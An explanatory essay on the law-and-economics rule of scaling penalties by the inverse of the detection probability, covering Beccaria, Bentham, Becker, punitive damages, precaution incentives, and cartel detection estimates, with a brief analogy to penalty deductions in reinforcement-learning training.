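# Scaling penalties by the inverse probability of detection

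## What the multiplier is and where it came from

The multiplier principle is a rule from the economic analysis of law for setting penalties when some offenders escape them. A court or regulator that follows it sets the penalty by dividing the money value of a harm by the chance that such a harm ends in a penalty. The aim is for an offender who weighs the risk beforehand to face, on average, a penalty equal to the harm. The reasoning goes back to eighteenth-century penal reformers, and economists gave it its modern form after 1968. The rule has an obvious application to harms by AI systems, because victims may not notice these harms or may be unable to trace them to their source.

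Suppose a company does 10 million euros of harm to other people, and harms of this kind lead to a penalty half the time. If the penalty equals the harm, the expected penalty is 5 million euros, so the company expects to pay for only half of the harm. Doubling the penalty to 20 million raises the expected penalty to 10 million, which equals the harm.

Write h for the harm and p for the detection rate, meaning the chance that a given harm ends in a penalty. The rule is then

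penalty = h/p

and it works because p × (h/p) = h. The multiplier is 1/p, the number that turns the harm into the penalty; in the example it is 2. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the field, take a harm of $1,000 and a detection rate of 25%, and arrive at a fine of $4,000. "Detection" is a slightly misleading word for p, since it is not enough for somebody to notice the harm. Somebody must also attribute it to the right offender, pursue the case and prove it, and a failure at any of these stages leaves the offender with nothing to pay.

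The multiplier sets the expected penalty equal to the harm, rather than to some larger sum that would stop the conduct altogether, so that the company is deterred only when the harm exceeds its gain. Suppose the conduct would earn the company 7 million. With a penalty of 10 million, the company goes ahead because its gain exceeds the expected penalty of 5 million, and everyone taken together ends up 3 million worse off. With a penalty of 20 million, it holds back. If the conduct would earn 12 million instead, the company goes ahead even under the multiplier, and on the economists' accounting it should, because the gain exceeds the harm by 2 million. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, acknowledge that some writers question whether gains from harmful acts should always count as a social benefit. If those gains should not always count, society would want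 more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, and h/p becomes a minimum rather than a target.

### Liability, damages and deterrence

How exact the multiplier has to be depends on the rule of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it failed to take the required care. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey illustrates the difference with a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or haul it to a disposal site, assuming the authorities always catch it if it pollutes. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whenever it pollutes, so it pollutes only when hauling would cost more than the harm. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if hauling would have cost less than the harm, so it behaves the same way. But the fault-based rule requires more information, because the authorities have to know the cost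 of hauling as well as the harm.

When detection is uncertain, a rough estimate of p does less damage under fault-based liability than under strict liability, provided that courts judge fault correctly. In their 1998 survey, Polinsky and Shavell imagine a $700 precaution that would prevent a $1,000 harm, again with a detection rate of 25%. A $4,000 fine for lacking the precaution has an expected cost of $1,000, so the firm prefers to spend the $700. Any fine above $2,800 would have the same effect, and a $40,000 fine would do no damage, since the firm can avoid it by taking the precaution. Under strict liability, even a careful firm pays for whatever harm remains, so a multiplier set too high will push it out of activities that are worth more than the harm they do. But if courts misjudge fault under fault-based liability, firms may overspend on precautions to avoid very large fines.

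An injurer may have to pay a regulator's fine or damages in a victim's lawsuit. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, and punitive damages are anything the court awards beyond that. If a court ordered the company in the example to pay 20 million euros in damages, 10 million would be compensatory and 10 million punitive. According to Latourette (2009), punitive damages in American law began as a way to compensate victims for intangible injuries that had no other remedy, and only later served purely to punish. Courts now generally reserve them for exceptionally blameworthy conduct.

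That last condition shows how easily compensation, desert and deterrence can be confused. Compensation concerns the victim's loss, here 10 million. The multiplier compensates poorly because, when it is applied to damages, victims who win receive twice their loss and victims of undetected harms receive nothing. Desert concerns how wrongful the conduct was. Deliberate concealment aside, a company is no more to blame because its harm was hard to detect, so desert gives no reason to divide by p. Deterrence concerns what the next company will do, which depends directly on its chance of escaping punishment. The multiplier is a rule of deterrence, so someone who thinks punishment should track desert can reject it even if the arithmetic is correct.

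American courts have used the deterrence argument without fully adopting it. *Don't let the bed bugs bite* (2003), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a suit by guests against the Motel 6 chain over bedbugs, in which punitive damages were about 37 times compensatory damages. Judge Richard Posner defended a high multiple where a wrong is unlikely to come to light or the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Both reasons concern the detection rate in its full sense, because a wrongdoer escapes the penalty whether nobody notices the harm or nobody sues over it. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court wanted penalties predictable enough that even a "bad man", who cares only about what the law will do to him, can work out the stakes. A published multiplier would meet that demand. It is harder to reconcile with the Court's wish that defendants also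 face a fair probability of suffering alike for like damage. Under a multiplier, two companies that each do 10 million euros of harm pay very different sums if one kind of harm is easy to find and the other is not.

### Beccaria, Bentham and Becker

In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese reformer Beccaria argued for mild punishments that offenders could count on receiving. He wrote that a punishment suffices if its evil exceeds the good that the offender expects from the crime, and that the calculation should include how certain the punishment is. Anything beyond that is "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical." The passage already contains the idea that a larger punishment can make up for a less certain one, but Beccaria distrusted this approach. He thought that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one that leaves hope of escape. He also argued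 that severity is limited by how much the human body can suffer, and that laws that are too cruel end in impunity.

Jeremy Bentham turned the idea into a rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argued that a punishment is wasted unless it outweighs the profit of the offence. The profit is usually certain and immediate, while the punishment is uncertain and delayed, so Rule 7 of his chapter on proportion requires the punishment to grow in magnitude "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty", and Rule 8 makes the same correction for delay.

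Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham with having noted essentially the formula h/p. Bentham did divide by p, but in Rule 7 he divides the offender's profit, not the victim's harm. In the running example, if the company stands to earn 7 million euros, the penalty under Bentham's rule is just above 14 million, against 20 million under h/p. If it stands to earn 12 million, the penalty under his rule is a little over 24 million, which deters conduct that h/p would not. A profit-based penalty is meant to prevent the offence, whereas a harm-based one makes the offender take the harm into account but leaves the choice to the offender.

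Bentham proposed a second way to increase the penalty. Where an offence is plainly a habit, as with frauds against the coinage, he would also charge the offender for the earlier offences that probably went unpunished. He conceded that this was a severe and "random mode of calculation", but saw no way to avoid it when the chance of detection is very small. The two methods give much the same result. A coiner with a one-in-two chance of being caught for each fraud will, on average, have committed two by his first arrest, so charging him for both doubles the penalty, just as dividing it by one half does. Applying both methods in full would count the undetected frauds twice.

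Economists then left the subject nearly alone until Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker asked a larger question than how big a fine should be. He wanted to know how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how hard it should punish them, given that both cost something. His answer was to minimise the total loss

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

where O is the number of offences and f is the punishment of a convicted offender. D is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, and C is the cost of catching and convicting. The last term is the cost of the punishments themselves: p·O offences end in conviction, and each costs the offender f and society b times f. For fines b is about zero, since what the offender loses somebody else receives. For prison it is above one, because the prisoner suffers and the public also pays for the guards. Fleury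 (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, draws out the consequence that there is an optimal amount of crime, since fighting crime is costly too.

The multiplier appears in a simplified case of this model. If offenders are punished by fines, b is zero, and if convictions also cost nothing, only D is left. D is smallest when one more offence would benefit the offender exactly as much as it harms everyone else. To keep offences at that level, the expected punishment must equal the harm done by the marginal offence. Because convictions are free, Becker sets p to one and concludes that the fine should equal the harm. The division by p comes only in a footnote about antitrust law, where he remarks that fines should exceed the harm if conviction is less than certain, and that the chance of avoiding conviction is the intellectual justification for punitive awards such as triple damages.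 If the offender is risk-neutral, meaning that he regards an even chance of losing 20 million as no better or worse than a sure loss of 10 million, the fine should be exactly h/p, the harm divided by the probability of conviction.

Becker shows that once the formula includes the cost of enforcement, offenders should pay for the cost of catching them as well as for the harm. If each harm in the running example added an average of 1 million euros to the authority's costs, counting both the harms it punishes and those it misses, the expected penalty should be 11 million euros and the penalty 22 million.

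Becker also saw a practical advantage in tying fines to harm, again using antitrust as his example. Economists disagreed about whether some restraints of trade do more good than harm. If the fine equals the harm, the authority doesn't have to settle that dispute in advance, because firms will drop the restraints that do more harm than good and pay the fine to continue the rest. The authority still has to measure the harm, which Becker admitted is hard.

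### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation in the running example holds only if p is known, p stays fixed, the company can pay, and the company responds to the expected penalty. Each of these conditions can fail independently. If the authority believes it punishes half of all harms but actually punishes a quarter, its 20 million euro penalty has an expected value of 5 million, the same as a penalty with no multiplier for a harm punished half the time. If the true rate is 80%, the expected penalty is 16 million, and under strict liability the company will give up conduct worth considerably more than the harm it causes.

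The penalty may affect p. Beccaria's remark about impunity suggests this, and Becker allows that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. If doubling the penalty halved the conviction rate, the expected penalty would not rise. Offenders can also lower p through careful planning, good lawyers or bribery. Because p also depends on public spending on enforcement, Becker treated it as a choice. In his model, very high fines and very little enforcement are best when offenders are risk-neutral. He pointed out that Bentham's advice to punish more severely as certainty falls is sound when p is set by outside factors, but that when a society chooses both p and f, their best values often rise and fall together.

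A company with only 15 million euros cannot pay a penalty of 20 million, so its expected penalty is capped at 7.5 million. The company could have paid for the harm itself in full, but the multiplier raises the penalty above what the company owns.

The remaining assumption is that offenders calculate, and that they treat a doubled penalty as making up for a halved chance of paying it. Bentham held that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others, and most reliably where money is at stake. Even an offender who calculates well may not treat the two changes as cancelling out. Beccaria, like many others, believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker showed that in his model this implies that offenders like risk. Such an offender fears an even chance of losing 20 million less than a sure loss of 10 million, so a fine of h/p deters too little. Offenders who dislike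 risk are easier to deter, and Polinsky and Shavell expect the best fine for them to be lower than h/p, though they note that exceptions are possible in principle.

### The company and the AI system

When an AI system causes harm, there are two possible targets for the penalty. One is the company that built or operates the system. Everything above then applies in its ordinary sense, with h as the victims' loss in money and p as the chance that a regulator or a claimant finds the harm, traces it to the company and wins.

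The company can also penalise the system during training. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a training process scores the system's behaviour and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score is called the reward, and a penalty is a deduction from it. Suppose the developer wants a forbidden behaviour to carry an average penalty of 10 points, but its checks catch the behaviour only half the time. Deducting 10 points each time the behaviour is caught gives an average penalty of 5, so the deduction has to be 20. This is the same formula as before, with points instead of euros.

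The resemblance may not go much further. A deduction compensates nobody and takes nothing from anyone's assets. A company's managers can read a statute and weigh the odds before they act, whereas training changes the system after each score, whether or not the system represents the odds in any form. The two detection rates can also differ, since a developer might catch nine in ten instances of a behaviour in training while regulators find one in ten of the harms that the same behaviour causes in use. The developer chooses the checks and the size of the deduction, so a legal fine affects the system only through what the company decides to change. Bentham, Becker, and Polinsky and Shavell wrote about people and firms. Their claims about how offenders behave are directly relevant to the company, but using the formula for the system requires separate evidence.

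## Calculating the penalty when the detection rate is known

If the authority knows the detection rate, most of what remains is arithmetic. In a lawsuit, part of the penalty repays the victim, so the court has to work out how much to add. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the multiplier principle to that question. Total damages should equal h/p, and taking away the compensatory part leaves

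punitive damages = h/p − h = h(1 − p)/p

For a harm of 10 million euros, punitive damages are about 1.1 million at a detection rate of 90%, 10 million at 50%, and 30 million at 25%. Yun (2001), in *Publicity and the Optimal Punitive Damage Multiplier*, calls the fraction (1 − p)/p the punitive multiplier. It is one less than the multiplier 1/p, and the two are easy to confuse. If a court took "a multiplier of 2" to mean adding twice the harm to compensatory damages, it would charge the company 30 million instead of 20 million.

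When p is one, the punitive part is zero. Polinsky and Shavell therefore argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this reasoning, a company that does something outrageous in full public view owes only compensation, because it could never have expected to get away with it, while a company that behaved no worse than its competitors may owe far more if victims rarely trace such harms to their source. Calandrillo (2012) would likewise drop the requirement of reprehensible or intentional conduct, whether the defendant escaped liability earlier by design or by luck. The offender's wealth does not appear in the formula either. In the Cato Institute's *Philip Morris v. Williams* brief, which they co-wrote, Polinsky and Shavell argue that large and small companies generally have the same reason to take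 precautions when damages equal the harm. However, Sharkey (2013) writes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the U.S. Supreme Court has all but rejected the deterrence rationale in favour of retribution.

In the formula, p is the chance of detection the company faced when it decided how to act. By the time a court sets damages, somebody has noticed the harm, sued and won. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, warns against estimating p only for companies that behaved this way and also left enough evidence to lose in court. For that group p is always one, so the multiplier has no effect. The court should instead start from what the company knew when it chose its level of care. The company's choice depends on its own belief about p, so a correctly calculated penalty will not deter a company that wrongly thinks nobody can catch it.

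### When precautions change the detection rate

So far the company has only chosen whether to engage in the harmful conduct. Most companies also choose how carefully to act, and their care can change p. Craswell imagines a firm whose activities carry a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm. The firm could alter its operations to reduce the harm from a leak to $5 million, without changing the risk. The expected harm would then fall from $60,000 to $50,000, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

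Suppose a firm has a 1% chance of causing $6 million in harm, and a $5,000 alteration would reduce that harm to $5 million. The alteration would save everyone else $10,000 in expected harm. If the detection rate is 25% and damages equal the harm, the firm's expected liability is $15,000 without the alteration (0.01 × 0.25 × $6 million) and $12,500 with it. The firm would save only $2,500 in liability, so it won't spend $5,000 on the alteration. Multiplying damages by four, the inverse of the detection rate, raises them to $24 million without the alteration and $20 million with it. Expected liability then falls from $60,000 to $50,000 if the firm makes the alteration, and this $10,000 saving exceeds the $5,000 cost.

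This is the standard argument for the multiplier, and it assumes that p stays at 25% whatever the firm does. If the alteration also lowers the detection rate from 25% to 10%, and damages equal the harm, expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000, so the firm saves $10,000 without a multiplier. The firm still pays much less on average than the harm it does, but its decision to make the alteration depends on the difference between the two expected payments, which equals the reduction in harm.

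If a court now applies a multiplier of four to every firm, expected liability is $60,000 without the alteration and $20,000 with it, so a firm would spend up to $40,000 on a precaution worth $10,000. Too much care is wasteful, just as too little is. Shavell (2002) explains in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that the aim is to minimise the sum of the cost of care and expected losses. In his example, spending 3 on moderate care cuts expected losses from 15 to 10, but spending another 3 cuts them only to 8, which makes society poorer by 1.

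A multiplier of four deters too much here, even though the usual formula gives exactly four for the careless firm and ten for the careful one, whose detection rate is 10%. A multiplier of four therefore undercharges careful firms, which makes it more attractive to become one. Setting the multiplier by the average detection rate is worse. If a third of firms take the precaution, the average is 20% and the multiplier is five, which gives each firm a $50,000 incentive to make a $10,000 improvement.

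A single multiplier for all firms can still give the right incentive if the authority chooses it differently. Write h₀ and p₀ for the harm and the detection rate without the precaution, and h₁ and p₁ for the same quantities with it. The best constant multiplier in this two-way choice is

m = (h₀ − h₁) / (p₀h₀ − p₁h₁)

The top line is the harm that the precaution prevents in each leak. The bottom line is what the precaution saves the firm in expected damages per leak when there is no multiplier. With p falling from 25% to 10%, in millions, this gives (6 − 5)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 1. Other values of p₁ give quite different answers:

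| Detection rate with the precaution | Firm's saving with no multiplier | Best constant multiplier | 1/p for the careful firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no change) | $2,500 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 | 20 |

In the last row, damages equal to the harm already deter too much, and firms should pay only 80% of the harm they cause. The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions, so if a legislature raised everyone's multiplier because careful firms were escaping more often, it would make the error larger.

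The best constant multiplier also depends on the size of the harm. If leaks did $8 million of harm without the precaution and $7 million with it, the precaution would still be worth $10,000. But with p falling from 25% to 20%, the best constant multiplier would drop from 2 to 1.67, because cutting the chance of paying by five percentage points saves the firm more when the penalty is larger. Rules of causation can raise the multiplier again. If a careless firm can prove that $7 million of the $8 million in harm would have happened even with proper care, a court may charge it only for the remaining $1 million. A careful firm then pays nothing, and the best constant multiplier is again 4.

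How far p falls as behaviour improves is an empirical question, but Craswell gives reasons to expect at least some fall in most legal systems. Investigators may spend more time tracing large leaks than small ones. Prosecutors with limited budgets concentrate on serious offences, and victims with large losses have more reason to hire a lawyer. Courts are more likely to clear a defendant who took nearly all the right precautions. The share of the harm that courts charge for can also fall as behaviour improves. Suppose p stays at 25%, but courts give careful firms the benefit of the doubt and charge them for only $1 million of their $5 million, while careless firms pay for $5 million of their $6 million. The saving is again $10,000, although every firm pays for less than the harm it caused and most pay nothing. But p does not always fall with better behaviour. The chance that a police officer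 is watching the road does not depend on how fast a driver goes, and a firm may work harder to conceal a serious offence.

### Recalculating the multiplier for each firm

The original formula still works when p varies, as long as the court uses each defendant's own p. When the precaution lowers p from 25% to 10%, a careless firm pays four times $6 million, or $24 million. A careful firm pays ten times $5 million, or $50 million, which is more than twice as much for a smaller harm.

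The higher damages for careful firms seem less strange when added up over many leaks. Of 100 leaks by careless firms, 25 lead to damages of $24 million each, for a total of $600 million, or $6 million per leak. Of 100 leaks by careful firms, 10 lead to damages of $50 million each, for a total of $500 million, or $5 million per leak. Each group pays for exactly the harm it does. Craswell describes the rising multiplier as a kind of tax on improvement. It cancels what a careful firm would otherwise save through its lower chance of paying, so the firm saves only by doing less harm.

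A judge would have trouble explaining that award to the careful firm, and Craswell accepts that it may offend people's sense of justice. Few if any legal systems recalculate the multiplier this way. American antitrust law triples damages for everybody, and most civil suits use no multiplier at all. But recalculating has two advantages. The court needs to know only the harm that happened and the detection rate the defendant faced. To set the best constant multiplier, it would also have to estimate what both would have been if the defendant had behaved a little better or worse. Recalculating also gives firms the right incentive to limit how much of the activity they undertake. If there is no multiplier and p falls to 10%, a careful firm expects to pay $5,000 for operations that do $50,000 of expected harm. It has the right incentive to alter its operations, but it will still take on work that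 is worth $20,000 to it and does $50,000 of harm to other people. Under the recalculated multiplier, it expects to pay the full $50,000 and turns the work down.

A constant multiplier is practical because a legislature or agency can set it once, using statistics that no jury could assemble, and adjust it later. The same is true of a constant fine, such as a fixed sum for running a stop sign. Since a fixed fine does not shrink when the harm does, a firm gains from better behaviour only if p falls. If the precaution lowers p from 25% to 20%, Craswell puts the right fine at $20 million, below both the $24 million and the $25 million that h/p would give. If p fell only to 24%, the fine would have to be $100 million. If p did not fall at all, no fixed fine could give a firm a reason to make its leaks smaller.

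### Why fault-based rules need less precision

All these calculations assume either strict liability or courts that sometimes mistakenly find careful firms at fault. If courts judge fault perfectly, the penalty only has to make care the cheaper choice. Suppose the law requires the toxic-leak alteration whenever it costs less than $10,000. At a detection rate of 25%, a penalty of $4 million is enough, so ordinary damages of $6 million are already sufficient. A penalty of $24 million would be enough even if the true rate were 5%.

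But real courts make mistakes in both directions. If a careful firm still faces a 5% or 10% chance of losing, the table above applies, and a multiplier that is too high or too low does harm. Craswell thinks most fault-based rules are like this. He also counts many rules that lawyers call strict as fault-based, since a manufacturer is liable for a dangerous design only if the court judges the design unreasonable. One remedy is to reserve very large penalties for conduct, such as gross negligence, that no court would confuse with reasonable care. Fault-based rules also have a problem that no multiplier can fix. The firm that has made the alteration pays nothing for the remaining $50,000 of expected harm, so it has no reason to do less of the activity.

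### Harm or gain

Bentham's version of the rule started from the offender's profit. This appeals to an authority that can read a company's accounts but would have to piece together the harm from thousands of victims. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) compares penalties based on gain with penalties based on harm. The two deter equally well if courts measure everything correctly and hold people liable only for acts that do more harm than good.

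A penalty based on the offender's gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from an act, and the court estimates the gain at $950 and takes that amount. The offender keeps $50, so he goes ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the court charges for the harm instead, he would still profit from causing $200,000 in harm only if the court estimated that harm at less than $1,000.

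Polinsky and Shavell calculate how much this matters in an imaginary population of one million people, whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100 and who know in advance what mistake the court will make in their case. When courts misjudge both quantities by at most $1, the total of gains minus harms falls 32% below its best level under gain-based penalties, and less than 1% under harm-based ones. When the error about harm can reach $25 and the error about gain stays at $1, the losses are 35% under gain-based penalties and 4% under harm-based ones. These figures depend on the imaginary population, and they found that gain-based penalties can occasionally do better when courts misjudge both quantities. But for any given size of error about gain, harm-based penalties are better if the error about harm is small enough, whereas a small enough error about gain does not always make gain-based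 penalties better. Under strict liability, gain-based penalties also deter people whose gain exceeds the harm, as Bentham's rule does.

Their model assumes that every offender pays. Including the detection rate strengthens the argument, because a mistake about p has the same effect as a mistake about the gain. Suppose the company in the running example stands to earn 7 million euros, and the authority believes p is 50% when it is really 40%. A gain-based penalty of just over 14 million has an expected value of about 5.6 million, so the company commits the offence and does 10 million of harm. The harm-based penalty of 20 million has an expected value of 8 million, which deters the company, as it would at any detection rate above 35%. An authority could add a safety margin to the gain, and American racketeering law allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. But at a detection rate of one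 half, doubling the gain only makes up for the offences that go unpunished, leaving no safety margin.

Gain-based penalties are easier to defend where society gives the offender's gain no weight, because deterring everyone then loses nothing of value. In their punitive damages article, Polinsky and Shavell mention malicious acts as a possible exception of this kind, because courts may need punitive damages to remove an illicit gain even if the offender had no chance of escaping. Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages*, models reckless conduct that the public finds outrageous and counts the desire for retribution alongside efficiency. He still finds that any punitive award lowers efficiency if the defendant decided rationally and already bore the full social cost. A court that awards punitive damages in that case gives up some efficiency for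 the sake of retribution.

### Counting the same loss twice

A company's total expected loss from causing a harm should equal the harm, whoever imposes the loss. If the company in the running example pays 10 million euros in damages whenever it is fined, the fine should be 10 million, because the two together make the required 20 million. Often a company pays one without the other. Suppose victims win 10 million in damages after 30% of harms, and the regulator separately imposes a fine after 50%. The expected damages are 3 million, which leaves 7 million for the fine to cover, so the fine should be 14 million. A regulator that ignored the lawsuits and charged 20 million would bring the company's expected payments to 13 million for a harm of 10 million.

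Lost reputation works the same way from the company's point of view. If every penalty also drives away customers worth 4 million euros in profit, a penalty of 16 million is enough. Craswell notes that when the victims are themselves customers and understand the risks, the market may give a company enough reason to be careful even without liability. But bystanders have no business to take elsewhere, and customers don't leave over a harm that never becomes known, so an authority should make this deduction only where it has some evidence of lost business.

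Customers also pay for the multiplier. In another of Craswell's examples, product defects cause $5 million of harm and the maker is held liable a quarter of the time. A multiplier of four raises the liability that prices must cover from $1.25 million to $5 million. Every buyer pays more, while the few who sue successfully collect four times their loss. Craswell compares this to selling a lottery ticket with each product, and most people would presumably rather not buy the ticket.

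The hardest adjustment arises because larger awards draw more lawsuits. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli 2002) gives the simplest case. If one victim in ten sues, the usual formula gives a multiplier of ten. But if awards ten times as large persuade every victim to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm. The court therefore needs a multiplier that matches the share of victims who will sue once it is applied. If tripling damages would lead a third of victims to sue, a multiplier of three would be correct, even though only a tenth sue today.

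Hylton and Miceli assume that victims always know who harmed them and fail to sue only because suing is expensive. This assumption fits Judge Posner's example of losses too small to justify a lawsuit, but not harms that nobody notices. A larger award doesn't help victims of unnoticed harms unless it also pays for someone to look for those harms. Using data from two RAND Corporation studies of American litigation, Hylton and Miceli estimate that the multiplier should be about two for injury cases overall and for car accidents. They find no strong case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. They call these estimates preliminary. Their multiplier also makes the injurer pay victims' legal costs, which Hylton and Miceli count as part of the harm.

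Those costs can defeat the purpose of the penalty. Hylton and Miceli describe an injury that does $100 of harm and happens with a probability of 75%, or 25% if the injurer spends $20 on care. Each side would spend $61 on a lawsuit. If victims sue, the injurer takes care, and the total expected cost is $75.50, which is $20 for care plus a 25% chance of $222 in harm and legal costs. If victims cannot sue, the injurer takes no care, and the total is $75. The total cost is therefore slightly lower without lawsuits, although victims are worse off. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, also treat litigation costs as part of the social cost of an injury, so damages equal to the harm are not correct even when no injurer escapes.

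Publicity can raise p even when p was low because victims did not know about the harm. In Yun's model, a successful lawsuit may alert other victims of the same company. Suppose ten victims each lose $1,000 and have a 10% chance of discovering the cause. Those who discover it win half the time, so p is 5% and the punitive multiplier is 19. If each victory has an even chance of making news that raises the discovery rate to 40%, the right punitive multiplier falls to 14.2. The correction grows quickly with the number of victims. If there are 100 victims and news raises the detection rate from 10% to 90%, the punitive multiplier drops from 9 to about 0.35. If each victim lost $100,000, a court that kept the multiplier at 9 would award each successful victim $865,100 too much.

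## Estimating how often harm goes undetected

An authority cannot calculate the detection rate from its own files, because they contain only the harms that reached it. A regulator that wins 80% of its cases knows how often companies pay once it brings a case, but not how many other companies did similar harm unnoticed.

To see how much this matters, break p into the steps between a harm and a penalty. Suppose people notice half of all harms of some kind, trace half of those they notice to the right company, pursue half of those they trace, and prove 80% of the cases they pursue. Then

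p = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1

and the multiplier is ten, so a harm of 10 million euros calls for a penalty of 100 million. A regulator that mistook its 80% success rate in court for p would charge 12.5 million, and the company would expect to pay 1.25 million.

Each number in the chain has to be a share of the harms that got through the previous step. This matters when the harms that are easy to notice are also easy to trace. Suppose half of all harms are conspicuous, with a 90% chance that somebody notices them and a 90% chance that an investigator could trace them, while both chances are 10% for the other half. Overall, people notice half of the harms and investigators could trace half. The share that passes both steps is 41%, because nearly all the harms that people notice are conspicuous. Multiplying the two overall shares would give only 25%.

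Small errors in the links also compound. If each of the first three could be between 0.4 and 0.6, p could be between about 0.05 and 0.17, and the multiplier between just under 6 and nearly 20.

The main reason injurers escape liability depends on the kind of harm. Polinsky and Shavell observe that the victim of a broken contract obviously knows who broke it, and that accident victims usually know who injured them. In those cases, injurers tend to escape liability because victims decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost. Where victims can't easily identify the injurer, Polinsky and Shavell see a case for public enforcement. p then depends on how much the state spends on finding violators and proving their liability, so an estimate of p may be wrong if the enforcement budget changes.

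### Counting harms that nobody reported

The most direct method is the random audit, in which a party's conduct does not affect its chance of being inspected. Suppose a regulator supervises 10,000 firms and penalises 100 of them a year through ordinary enforcement. It then thoroughly inspects 500 firms chosen at random and finds violations at 50. If that rate holds across all the firms, there are about 1,000 violators and ordinary enforcement catches a tenth of them, so the multiplier is about 10. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 740 to 1,260 violators, which puts the multiplier between 7.4 and 12.6.

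That calculation assumes that inspectors find every violation at the firms they visit. If they find only half, there are 2,000 violators and the multiplier should be 20. Random audits also work badly for rare harms. If one firm in a thousand is in violation, 500 inspections will most likely find nothing.

A victim survey asks a random sample of people whether they have suffered a particular harm. It picks up harms that victims noticed but never reported, provided that people remember them and describe them accurately. It misses harms that victims did not notice. In the four-link example, even a perfect survey would leave out the first link and put p at 0.2, so the penalty would be half of what it should be.

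Testers can estimate the detection rate by planting harmless violations, such as carrying dummy weapons through airport security, and counting how many are caught. This avoids the problem of the unknown total, because the testers know how many violations they planted. The result applies to real offenders only if their violations are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. It also usually measures only how often violations are noticed, since planted violations don't go to court.

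Authorities can also ask experts. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg*, mentions two surveys from the 1980s in which American and European antitrust lawyers put the detection rate for cartels below 50%. However, lawyers mostly see cases that someone has already detected.

### What the cartel studies measure

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers. Customers rarely know that they are overpaying, and a random inspection could easily miss the agreement, so economists have tried to infer the number of hidden cartels from the ones that authorities catch. These estimates directly affect how large fines should be. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), a study of Peru, uses Bentham's version of the rule as its benchmark, under which the fine is at least the illegal profit divided by the probability of detection.

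The best-known estimate is based on how long cartels last. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, collected the durations of price-fixing conspiracies from US Department of Justice cases and fitted a statistical model of how conspiracies begin and end. If a cartel has the same chance of ending each year, shorter durations imply a higher chance. Bryant and Eckard concluded that federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a conspiracy in a given year. Their sample consisted of 184 convictions between 1961 and 1988, according to Harrington and Wei (2017) in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*. Harrington and Wei also cite estimates of about 13% a year from a study of 86 European Commission convictions and 24% from a study of more than 200 cartels in developing countries.

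Harrington and Wei show that the American figure of 15% is an upper limit on the chance that authorities discover a cartel in a given year. A cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out, and researchers can estimate only the combined chance of these from how long cartels last. Many later writers have treated the figure as the share of cartels that authorities catch, and Harrington and Wei admit that one of them had made the same mistake. Even the true yearly chance of discovery would differ from that share, because a cartel that lasts for years runs the risk every year.

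In all four situations in the table, cartels have a 15% chance of ending each year and last 6.7 years on average. The table uses Harrington and Wei's simplifying assumption that authorities are as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any other year.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share of cartels ever caught | Multiplier on the cartel's total harm |
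|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 10.5% | 33% | 3 |
| 1% | 14.1% | 7% | 15 |

Data on durations cannot show which of these rows is correct, because they are consistent both with every cartel eventually paying and with almost none doing so. Harrington and Wei therefore reject the claim, made in an economists' brief to a US appeals court, that such estimates suggest more than two-thirds of conspiratorial activity goes undetected.

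A yearly rate is still useful if the authority applies it to a yearly harm. Suppose the figures in the third row apply to a cartel that does 10 million euros of harm each year. The authority can charge 200 million, which is one year's harm divided by the yearly chance of discovery. Or it can charge three times the cartel's total harm, which is also 200 million for a cartel of average length. If it mixes the two methods by dividing the total harm by the yearly chance of discovery, the average penalty exceeds 1.3 billion, nearly seven times too much.

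Harrington and Wei find that caught cartels last as long on average as cartels in general if all cartels face the same odds of collapse and discovery, because discovery then removes the same fraction of cartels at every age. When cartels differ, the average duration of those caught can be biased in either direction. Cartels that are easier to find are both short-lived and overrepresented among those caught, which makes the average too low. Cartels that are prone to collapse often disappear before anyone finds them, which makes it too high. In most of their simulations the error is below 20%, though in a few it exceeds a third. After allowing for this bias, they estimate a 17% chance each year that a cartel collapses or is discovered.

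Ormosi instead borrowed a method from ecology called capture-recapture. In the simplest version, an ecologist catches 100 animals, marks them and releases them. If 15 of the 60 animals in a later catch are marked, the first catch probably took about a quarter of the population, which would then be about 400 animals. This inference assumes that the population has not changed and that every animal is equally easy to catch. If an authority monitors previously fined firms more closely than others, it will recapture too many of them, and the method will underestimate the population and overestimate the detection rate.

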